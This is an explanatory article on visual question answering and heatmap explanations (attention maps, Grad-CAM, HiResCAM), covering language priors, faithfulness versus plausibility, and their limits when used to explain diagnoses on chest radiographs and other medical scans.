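# Visual question answering and heatmap explanations, and their use on medical images

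## What is visual question answering, and how could it explain a medical image?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image in words. Given a photograph of a pizza and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", a VQA system should return a number. To answer whether the pizza is vegetarian, the system has to identify the toppings and also needs knowledge of what vegetarians eat. Both questions come from the dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) presented in *VQA*, which set out the task in its open-ended form. They showed online workers about 205,000 photographs, asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot", and collected ten answers to each question from other workers. A system's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten workers gave the same answer. In the dataset, 89% of answers are a single word.

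The same format can be used with a radiograph, the image an X-ray machine produces. A clinician with a chest radiograph might ask "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air between the lung and the chest wall) and then "On which side?". *ReXVQA* (2025) is a dataset of about 696,000 such questions, paired with 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The questions cover whether a finding is present, where it is, and which diagnoses could explain it.

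A network that classifies radiographs typically returns a label and a probability, and a doctor who doubts the label cannot ask it questions. Researchers have mostly addressed that doubt with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the label. A visual question answering system could in principle explain more, because a doctor could ask it about the image. Whether it does depends a good deal on how it arrives at its answers.

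### The parts of a classic system

Most of the early systems that Gupta (2017) describes in *Survey of Visual Question Answering* process the image with a network and the question with an encoder, combine the two results, and choose among possible answers.

The image network is usually a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters over the picture in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. One feature map might respond to wheels and another to fur. In a network for radiographs, one might respond to the edges of ribs. By its last stage, ResNet-50, a common image network, reduces a picture 384 pixels wide to a grid 12 cells wide, so any heatmap built on that grid starts out blurry.

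The question encoder turns the words into a list of numbers as well. The best 2015 model of Agrawal and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary. To combine the two, the model brings image and question to the same length, 1,024 numbers each, and multiplies them entry by entry:

h = tanh(W·v) ⊙ tanh(U·q)

The vector v represents the image, q represents the question, W and U are learned matrices, and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. A small network then converts h into a probability for each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, and the model outputs the most probable one. Those 1,000 answers cover about 83% of the answers that people gave, and the model cannot give any other answer, however good its image network is.

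How a model can be explained depends partly on where v comes from. The 2015 model took v from a late layer of the image network, where 4,096 numbers describe the whole scene and none corresponds to a particular place. Later systems kept the grid so that the question could give some cells more weight than others, and researchers display those weights as an attention map. Current vision-language models take images and text together and answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. They still have two inputs, so they share a difficulty with the earlier systems.

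### The language prior

A model may be able to answer correctly from the question alone, without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 2015 dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and tended to ask about things that were there. The answer a model would favour from the wording alone is called the language prior. Models of the period relied on it heavily. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes them answering "2" to "how many" questions almost regardless of what the image showed.

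Researchers usually measure the prior with a question-only baseline, a model that never receives the image. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, such a model answered 50.39% of the open-ended questions correctly, and adding the image raised that to 57.75%. People got 40.81% right when they had to guess without the image and 83.30% when they could see it. The question-only model did better than the people who were guessing, presumably because it had learned patterns in the dataset. Goyal and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by finding, for most questions, a second, similar photograph with a different answer, so that a model that ignores the image must get one of the two wrong. The strongest model they tested scored 60.36% on the old test questions and 54.22% on the balanced ones.

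The problem persists with newer models and with medical images. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models, including recent commercial ones, and they scored 49% to 60% without the image, against 57% to 94% with it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that a medical language model with no image scored 55.3% on yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, ahead of two systems that had the radiograph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions of *ReXVQA* with the images removed. It outscored the large multimodal models on the held-out test, and beat the radiologists by more than ten per cent on average.

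How well a model can answer without the image depends on how people build the questions. A question-only model reaches 85.48% on one test about pathology images in *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), whereas text-only accuracy drops close to chance on *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans. Each dataset therefore needs its own question-only baseline before anyone discusses explanations. If the answer came from the question's wording, a heatmap has no visual evidence for that answer to show. A classic system may still produce a heatmap, because its attention weights add up to one over the image and so land somewhere even when the image made no difference.

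### Three ways to judge a heatmap

Such an overlay is generally called a saliency map. It scores each part of an image by its supposed importance to a model's output. An attention map shows weights that the model computed while answering. Grad-CAM, the other classic method, is computed afterwards from the gradients of one chosen output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the decision, and that claim can be false for either kind of map.

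Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Researchers often test it by erasure, covering the highlighted parts of the image and measuring how much the output changes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot replace a test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Medical studies also measure localization, the overlap between the heatmap and the region an expert marked as the finding. A common score checks whether the hottest point falls inside that region.

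A heatmap of a pneumothorax can be faithful to the classifier and still mark the wrong place. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by passing a tube through the chest wall to drain the air, so radiographs with the label "pneumothorax" often show a tube as well, and a classifier can learn the tube as a shortcut. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on four public collections of chest radiographs. On some images, both attention-based maps and Grad-CAM highlighted the chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Such a map is faithful if the classifier did rely on the tube, but it fails on localization because the expert outlined the air. Its plausibility depends on the viewer, since a radiologist will recognise a tube as poor evidence, while someone less practised may be satisfied by a highlighted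 patch on the correct side of the chest.

Their measurements also gave different results for different standards. On one test set, the attention-based maps did well at erasure, with the classifier's confidence dropping quickly once the top-ranked patches were removed. Yet on average only about 16% of the highlighted area lay inside the outlined pneumothorax. Wollek and colleagues also mixed in fake heatmaps drawn from the experts' outlines, which therefore had perfect localization but no connection to the classifier. When the classifier was right, the three readers (a radiologist and two residents) called the fakes useful in 19 of 30 ratings and the real maps useful in about half. These numbers are small, but they give some reason to doubt that a radiologist's approval is a sign that a map reflects the model.

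Improving one property of a heatmap does not reliably improve another. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps would stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour on 36% of the scans, up from 27%. Of the scores on three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one worsened and one did not change.

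An explanation can help people judge a model's answers even if it has nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that comes with highlights on random content words whenever it is right and on random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation.

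### Why a question might explain more than one heatmap

A heatmap for "pneumothorax" is one fixed output, the same for every viewer. A question-driven explanation is a reply to something that the user asks about the image or the diagnosis. The case for it rests partly on how radiologists explain images to one another, which Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, studied by watching 7 radiologists and 6 radiology residents explain 12 radiographs to other practitioners. They transcribed the explanations and cut them into short segments by the kind of information each one carried. They found seven kinds:

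1. pointing out a region of interest on the image ("this blob");
2. naming what is there in radiological terms, such as a "ground glass opacity", and if need be saying how one can tell;
3. inferring an impression, that is, a likely diagnosis or a short list of them;
4. placing the impression in the patient's situation and proposing a next step, such as a CT scan;
5. hedging, which turned up at every stage;
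6. naming alternatives, for instance that the blob is an artifact of the imaging;
7. helping with the process of reading itself, such as what to check next.

Kaufman and Kirsh criticise a display that shows a heatmap over the chest with the caption "Pulmonary edema, p = 0.824". It gives a region, an impression and a probability that serves as a crude hedge, but it doesn't show how the appearance of the region supports the impression. A VQA system could explain this in answer to questions such as "What is the opacity at the left base?" or "Could it be an artifact?" As far as this study goes, that is a conjecture, because Kaufman and Kirsh observed people explaining to people and did not test whether a machine that explained in the same way would serve anyone better.

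In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) came closer to a working system. They surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send a patient for imaging and receive the report. They then designed a prototype with three physicians and tried it on six more participants, two of them medical students. They found that referring physicians often contact a radiologist because they have a specific question, and that radiologists want to know what the physician is looking for. This is usually a pneumothorax if the patient has chest pain, or the swallowed object if the patient has swallowed one.

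Radiologists and referring physicians also seem to want different things from an AI. Xie and colleagues use "explanation" for how the system got its result from the image's pixels, and "justification" for outside support, such as earlier scans, similar patients or the prevalence of the disease. They advise more explanation for radiologists, who care about low-level detail in the image, and more justification for referring physicians, who care whether the result is sound. The evidence about radiologists is limited, because only referring physicians were surveyed about AI and only one radiologist took part in the design sessions.

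Their first recommendation is to begin with a question from the physician, and they name VQA as the technology that could make this possible. But the participants who tried the prototype did not think the question box helped them understand the AI. They treated it as a filter to reach the relevant findings sooner, and gave their highest ratings to comparisons with other images. The comparisons also misled two participants, who mistook a justification for an explanation and believed that the AI had analysed the patient's earlier scans, when it took only a single radiograph as input.

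### Answers about an image and explanations of a diagnosis

That mistake is easy to make with any system that answers questions about a scan. If a single VQA model gives a diagnosis and the doctor asks why, the model computes its reply from the image and the conversation so far, and nothing guarantees that the reply describes the computation behind the diagnosis. In other systems, a classifier makes the diagnosis and a separate VQA model answers the questions. Unless someone has built a link between them, the two models share only the radiograph, so the answers contain no information about how the classifier works. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes, for vision-language tasks in general, between a sound argument for the correct answer and an accurate description of how the model decided.

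Training a model on good human explanations can make its own explanations plausible, but does not guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on explanations written by people as an example of this problem. The text-only model of Asadi and colleagues was given no radiographs, yet it wrote explanations of chest radiographs that were in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

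A separate VQA model can answer every question about an image correctly and still give the wrong explanation for the tube-reading classifier's diagnosis. When asked what shows the pneumothorax, the VQA model may correctly describe the thin line of the lung's edge with only dark air beyond it. This is a good reason to believe the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how the classifier reached it, because the classifier relied on the tube.

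## How does an attention-based model use a question to weight the image?

When a single vector describes the whole image, everything in the background also affects the answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* by using the question to weight each part of the image. In one example, the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle" is paired with a street photograph showing bicycles, baskets, a window and some dogs. Only the small part of the image that shows the dogs is relevant to the answer.

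### The stacked attention network

The system first rescales the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and runs it through VGGNet, a convolutional network. The last layer that still has a spatial layout contains 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. This divides the picture into 196 regions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels and described by 512 numbers, one from each feature map. Another layer turns the numbers for region i into a vector vᵢ of the same length as the question vector q. The question vector comes from an LSTM, or from a small convolutional network that slides over the words in groups of one, two and three.

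For every region, the network then computes a score and a weight:

hᵢ = tanh(W·vᵢ + U·q + b)

sᵢ = w·hᵢ

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₉₆))

The matrices W and U and the vectors b and w are learned parameters. The vector hᵢ combines the content of region i with the question, and sᵢ is the region's score, a single number. The third line applies the softmax function, which turns the 196 scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights pᵢ, laid out on the grid, form the attention map. To display the map, Yang and colleagues enlarge it from 14 by 14 to the size of the picture and blur it.

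The weights affect the answer through two further steps:

ṽ = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₁₉₆v₁₉₆

u = ṽ + q

Here ṽ is the weighted sum of the region vectors, and u is a refined query that combines the question with the image information from the first layer. A second attention layer, with its own learned parameters, repeats the computation with u in place of q. It adds its own weighted sum to u, and a final softmax layer converts the result into a probability for each possible answer. In the bicycle example, the first layer spreads its weight over the basket, the bicycle and the dogs, and the second concentrates on the dogs. The training data include the right answers but don't mark the relevant regions, so the network learns to favour the dogs only because doing so leads to better answers.

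The second layer raised accuracy slightly, from 56.9% to 57.6% on one split of the VQA data with the better of two question encoders. A third layer brought no further gain. The two-layer network beat the strongest earlier model that Yang and colleagues tested by 9.7 points on questions such as "what color" or "what kind", but by only 0.4 points on yes-or-no questions. They suggest that yes-or-no answers depend so heavily on the question that better use of the image adds little. This is relevant to radiology, where "Is there a pneumothorax?" is a typical question.

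### Why a bright region may add little

Suppose a picture has only three regions, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. An attention map therefore shows how the regions compare, but not whether any of them matched the question well.

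Now give each region a feature vector of just two numbers:

| Region | Score | Weight | Feature vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | (0.03, 0.03) | (0.02, 0.02) |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | (0.90, −0.50) | (0.22, −0.12) |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.06, 0.06) |

The weighted sum is (0.30, −0.04). Region A would be by far the brightest on a heatmap, but removing its contribution would only change the sum to (0.28, −0.06). Region C has less than a seventh of A's weight but adds about three times as much to the sum.

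A nearly empty region can get the top score because the terms U·q and b are the same for every region. A region whose vector is close to zero gets its score from these terms alone, and that score is the highest whenever the contents of the other regions lower theirs. Region A adds almost no content of its own to the sum, but its weight leaves less for the other regions, which shrinks the image's contribution relative to the question's. If the softmax ran over B and C only, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the sum would be (0.85, −0.18), nearly three times as long as it is with A included.

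### Weighting words and objects

Later designs changed what the model weights. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that some words of a question matter more than others. Someone who wants to know "how many horses" a picture shows can phrase the rest of the question in several ways, and those three words carry most of the meaning. Their model therefore gives weights to the words as well as to the regions. One version starts from a table that compares every word with every region:

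C = tanh(Qᵀ·M·V)

Q has one column per word, V has one column per region, and M is a learned matrix. The entry of C in row t and column n measures how well word t fits region n. The model uses C to compute image weights and word weights together. Another version alternates, first using a summary of the question to weight the image and then using the weighted image to weight the words.

The model weights the image at three levels (single words, phrases of up to three words and the whole question), so each answer comes with three image maps. When Lu and colleagues replaced the weights at one level with uniform ones, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the question level, 0.3 for the phrase level and 0.2 for the word level. The word-level maps look convincing because they mostly fall on objects, such as a bird or people's heads, but they contributed little to accuracy.

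*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with boxes around detected objects. A grid cuts through objects at arbitrary places, and choosing its size means trading fine detail against coverage. Instead, an object detector that recognizes 1,600 classes of everyday things outputs up to 100 boxes, each described by a vector of 2,048 numbers (the "bottom-up" part). The model then uses the question to weight each box (the "top-down" part). On a validation set, this model answered 63.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for the best grid version (7 by 7 cells), 57.9% for a finer 14 by 14 grid, and 56.3% for a version with no attention.

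Maps over boxes are easier to read because the weight falls on whole objects. When the question was "What room are they in?", the model put its weight on the stovetop and answered "kitchen". But the map can only highlight what the detector has boxed. If a similar system were used on radiographs and its detector had no box for the air of a small pneumothorax, the map could not highlight that air as a separate region, even if it was clearly visible in the image.

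### Many heads and no single map

Most current vision-language models are transformers, which process images and text as tokens. A token is a vector that stands for a patch of the image or a piece of a word. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, and then it combines the tokens as follows:

a = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d)

output = a₁·value₁ + a₂·value₂ + …

Here q is the query of the token that the model is updating, K holds the keys of the tokens it may draw on, d is the length of a key, and a is the resulting list of weights. In cross-attention, the query comes from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. This resembles the stacked attention network, except that a token's weight depends on its key, while the content it contributes depends on its value. A token can therefore receive a large weight even if its value adds almost nothing to the result.

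Many models, including the open model LLaVA-1.5, place image and text tokens in one sequence, where they share a fixed total of attention weight. Each layer has many attention units, or heads, each with its own learned matrices. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every word of its answer.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that averaging the attention heads' maps gave a map too noisy to show which object a text referred to, but a few individual heads located it well. To find these heads, they ran 1,000 photographs with descriptions through the model and kept the heads that put a substantial share of their weight on the image. They then counted how often each head's map was among the ten most compact. Together, the three heads with the highest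 counts produced a box that matched the described object in 86.5% of test cases. Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes, reached 87.0%.

Using the same heads for every picture was essential. When Kang and colleagues instead picked the three most suitable maps separately for each picture, the score of a larger LLaVA model fell from 87.2% to 67.4%, because a compact patch of weight can fall on the wrong part of the image. Anyone who looks through a thousand maps and shows the tidiest runs the same risk.

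These scores measure localization. The heads were selected by the shape of their maps, which, as *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) points out, does not establish that the model needs them. That paper instead identified heads by a causal test. Switching off the top 20, around 2% of all heads, lowered the accuracy with which models matched descriptions to image regions by up to 80 points, while switching off 20 random heads made almost no difference. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traced localization to a small set of heads, but found that classification involved a broader set spread over more layers. A map from a few heads may therefore explain fairly well where a model places an object, but less well what it calls the object, which is usually what a doctor wants to know.

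There is no agreed layer to display either. In the model that *SAGE* (2026) examined, the early and final layers weighted nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, and only the middle layers responded to it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) instead describes deep layers as the ones that focus on the evidence. *ConFoThinking* (2026) studied models that write out a region's coordinates before they answer. In some errors, the layers that combine image and text put most of their weight on the right region, but the model wrote the coordinates of the wrong one. The paper attributes this to attention drifting in the late layers.

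### Weight on irrelevant parts of the image

Some of the brightest spots in these maps are unrelated to the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 gives high weight to the same image tokens in a picture whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Most of these tokens lie in the background. They call them visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, which put a lot of weight on punctuation and on the marker that opens the text. The vectors of both kinds of sink have extreme values in the same few dimensions.

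Blocking the text tokens from drawing on the sinks barely changed performance, while blocking them from drawing on the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. A token's contribution can be measured by multiplying its weight by the transformed vector it applies to and taking the length of the result. By this measure, the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens despite their high weights, just like region A in the worked example.

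In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to the keys. In ten vision-language models, an image token became a sink when its key pointed in the same direction as the text sink's key. When they shifted the image token's key along that direction to a typical value, the weight went back to the text sink and the models' answers stayed the same.

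The evidence for deleting all sinks from a map before showing it is mixed. When Kang and colleagues moved weight from the sinks to other image tokens in selected heads, accuracy improved slightly on most tests, such as from 62.0% to 63.5% on one set of questions about photographs. When they did so in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. Perhaps in some heads the sinks keep the output small, as region A did. Other sinks arise earlier, in the vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of these and forms its own, whereas *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that sinks passed on from the encoder are crucial.

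### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before these models existed, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The main exchange, in 2019, was about text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then weight its words, for example to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They reasoned that weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

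For the first test, Jain and Wallace used two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word, and the change in output when the word is left out. They compared the resulting word rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. Attention and gradients correlated at 0.37 for film reviews, but only at about 0.1 for sorting messages about hockey from messages about baseball. In a simple model that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews was much higher, at around 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because its vector for one word also contains information about the others. The same concern applies to images, since convolutional layers and transformers both mix information from different places. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that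 the test is not conclusive, because gradients and word removal are not a ground truth about importance.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the model had put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured the word "was" and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions, such as when the model recognised diabetes from a hospital discharge summary. Shuffling then changed the prediction a lot, probably because such predictions depend on a few telltale words.

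Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. The attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text. A film review averages 179 words and the output is one number, so many weightings would be expected to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

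"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, the first of which sets all attention weights equal. On a news classification task, this barely lowered the score, from 0.964 to 0.960, and the paper concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped there. The test shows whether a model benefits from attention, but a useful attention layer could still give misleading maps. Among image models, the word-level maps of Lu and colleagues nearly fail this test.

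Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied little for one set of short film reviews. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable. This variation gives a baseline for judging adversarial weights, but a map that changes between training runs is a poor guide to what the evidence is.

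The third test used the learned weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the learned weights do pick out informative words. This doesn't establish that the original model relied on those words in the way the weights suggest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test addressed their own objection by training a complete second model to match the first one's predictions on all texts while using weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the second model reached the same accuracy with clearly different weights, although they could not diverge as far as when Jain and Wallace treated each text separately. Weights trained in this way were poor guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.700 with them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such models are a reason for caution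 for anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful account of a decision. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, which is a much weaker claim.

### The right region and the wrong answer

An image model can put its weight on the right region and still give the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues examined 100 mistakes made by the stacked attention network. The weight was on the wrong region in 22 of them and on the right region in 42, and the rest were ambiguous questions or faulty labels. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), four newer models answered questions about text in photographs, and they weighted the correct region about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B put its weight on the legs of three-legged animals and still miscounted them.

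A sharply focused attention map is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated the attention was in three families of small open models and found a correlation with correctness of 0.001. Masking the 30% of patches with the most weight still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. In *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026), reducing attention to the relevant regions also clearly lowered accuracy. The model needs information from those regions, but the map shows only how much weight they got. The answer also depends on what their values contain and how later layers use that information.

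*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) shows this on medical scans. It compares pairs of liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI scans labelled NC and CE, the usual abbreviations for non-contrast and contrast-enhanced. In the cases it examined, the model answered wrongly on the first scan of a pair and correctly on the second. For instance, when asked if a highlighted region contained a lesion, it answered "no" on the first and "yes" on the second. The two attention maps were nearly the same, so a radiologist who saw only the maps could not have told which answer was right.

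*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) responds to the dispute by questioning the use of attention to show faithfully which parts of the input mattered to an output, since saliency methods were designed for that purpose. Attention weights describe one intermediate step of the computation, whereas a gradient-based method starts from the output that needs explaining.

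## How does Grad-CAM make a heatmap for a chosen answer?

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), a method that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM starts from the score of one class, but it requires a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map down to one number, a step called global average pooling. A single fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, then turns these numbers into a score for each class. The score y of one class is

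y = w₁·mean(F₁) + w₂·mean(F₂) + …

where Fₖ is feature map k and wₖ is the weight that the class gives to it. The same score comes out if one adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and takes the average afterwards:

M(i, j) = w₁·F₁(i, j) + w₂·F₂(i, j) + …

y = mean(M)

The grid M is the class activation map. Its cells together account for the whole score. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

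Popular networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGGNet, ended in several fully connected layers. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They also used CAM on a simple VQA model, which worked because that model passes its image features straight to the layer that scores the answers. Most VQA systems combine the image with the question and process the result further, so CAM does not work on them.

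### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed this restriction in *Grad-CAM*. They kept the weighted sum of feature maps but took the weights from gradients, which any network trained in the usual way can supply. To explain one answer, they take its score y before the softmax and compute the gradient ∂y/∂Fₖ(i, j) for every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. This is the rate at which y would rise if the activation in that cell rose slightly. Averaging over the cells gives each feature map a single weight αₖ, and the heatmap L is the weighted sum, cut off at zero:

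αₖ = mean of ∂y/∂Fₖ(i, j) over all cells

L(i, j) = max(0, α₁·F₁(i, j) + α₂·F₂(i, j) + …)

If the network ends in global average pooling, a cell of Fₖ affects y only through the average. The gradient in every cell is then wₖ divided by the number of cells, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor. In other networks, the gradients depend on the image, so a feature map can get a large weight for one image and a small weight for another.

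The cut at zero removes cells that count against the answer, which often belong to other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left this step out, the method failed to locate the object in 75.0% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, up from 59.7%. They also tried earlier layers, whose cells each cover a smaller part of the image, and the maps became less accurate. They suspect that the last layer's coarse grid is why some maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Maps might miss the edge of the lung in a small pneumothorax for the same reason, since it is also a thin line.

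### Choosing the answer to explain

The score y can belong to any answer on the model's list, including answers the model did not give. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model "What color is the firehydrant?" about a hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

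This model had no attention mechanism, and it multiplied the image and question vectors entry by entry, like the 2015 model of Agrawal and colleagues. The question still affects the heatmap because the gradient passes back through that multiplication, which multiplies the gradient for each image entry by the matching question entry. This can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or reverse its sign.

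For models that write free text, the score can be the log probability of a word or a whole sentence. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with a captioning model. When the caption mentioned a man and a pizza, the map covered both but not a nearby woman the caption didn't mention.

Grad-CAM can make a clear map for an answer that the model rates as very unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16, a version of VGGNet, classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of the dog's breed fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as evidence that the method is robust. However, a heatmap for "pneumothorax" could likewise look convincing on a radiograph for which the model gives pneumothorax almost no probability.

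The software usually rescales every heatmap so that its hottest cell is fully bright, which hides the peak's original height. That height can help show whether an object is in the image at all. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a class as absent if its peak was below a threshold, and otherwise checked whether the peak fell on the right object. Grad-CAM was right in 70.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% for an earlier method called c-MWP.

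Maps for different answers are not always as distinct as in the hydrant example. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods in this family produce nearly identical maps for different classes, and that later variants of Grad-CAM, though smoother or better at localization, do not fix this. A radiologist who sees a heatmap for "pneumonia" would therefore do well to compare it with the one for "pulmonary edema". If both mark the same area, the heatmaps give no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

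Selvaraju and colleagues proposed two variants. One reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map shows regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the answer. This reverses the sign of the whole weighted sum, so the map shows exactly the cells that ordinary Grad-CAM sets to zero. For a radiograph, it could show which regions count as evidence against pneumonia.

The other variant, Guided Grad-CAM, adds fine detail. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values on the way. Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures of details such as whiskers and stripes, but they look almost the same whether the chosen class is "cat" or "dog". In a test with photographs of two objects, online workers had to identify which object a map was meant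 to explain. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the better result is modest.

### What the averaging can hide

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, although the same pattern may support an answer in one place and count against it in another. Suppose a network has a single feature map of 2 by 2 cells, followed by one fully connected layer. The map's pattern appears only in the top-left cell, where it counts against the answer. It would count in favour of the answer in any of the other three cells.

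| | Top left | Each of the other three cells |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | +2 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient in that cell | −4 | 0 |

The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks the top-left cell with +2, as the only evidence for the answer. But that cell actually lowers the score by 4. The three positive gradients mean that the score would rise if the pattern appeared in the other cells, and averaging applies them to the top-left cell, the only place where the pattern does appear.

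Draelos and Carin noticed this problem and proposed a remedy in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

H(i, j) = ∂y/∂F₁(i, j)·F₁(i, j) + ∂y/∂F₂(i, j)·F₂(i, j) + …

In the example, this gives −4 at the top left, and setting negative values to zero leaves the map blank. If a network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the cells of H add up to the answer's score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that, for such networks, HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score.

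The proof covers fewer cases than the title suggests. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling, where the gradient is the same in every cell, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin say neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. The fire hydrant model also processes its image features further before it scores the answers, so the proof does not apply to it either. A "location" here is a cell of the last feature map, and earlier layers have mixed information from a wide area of the image into it.

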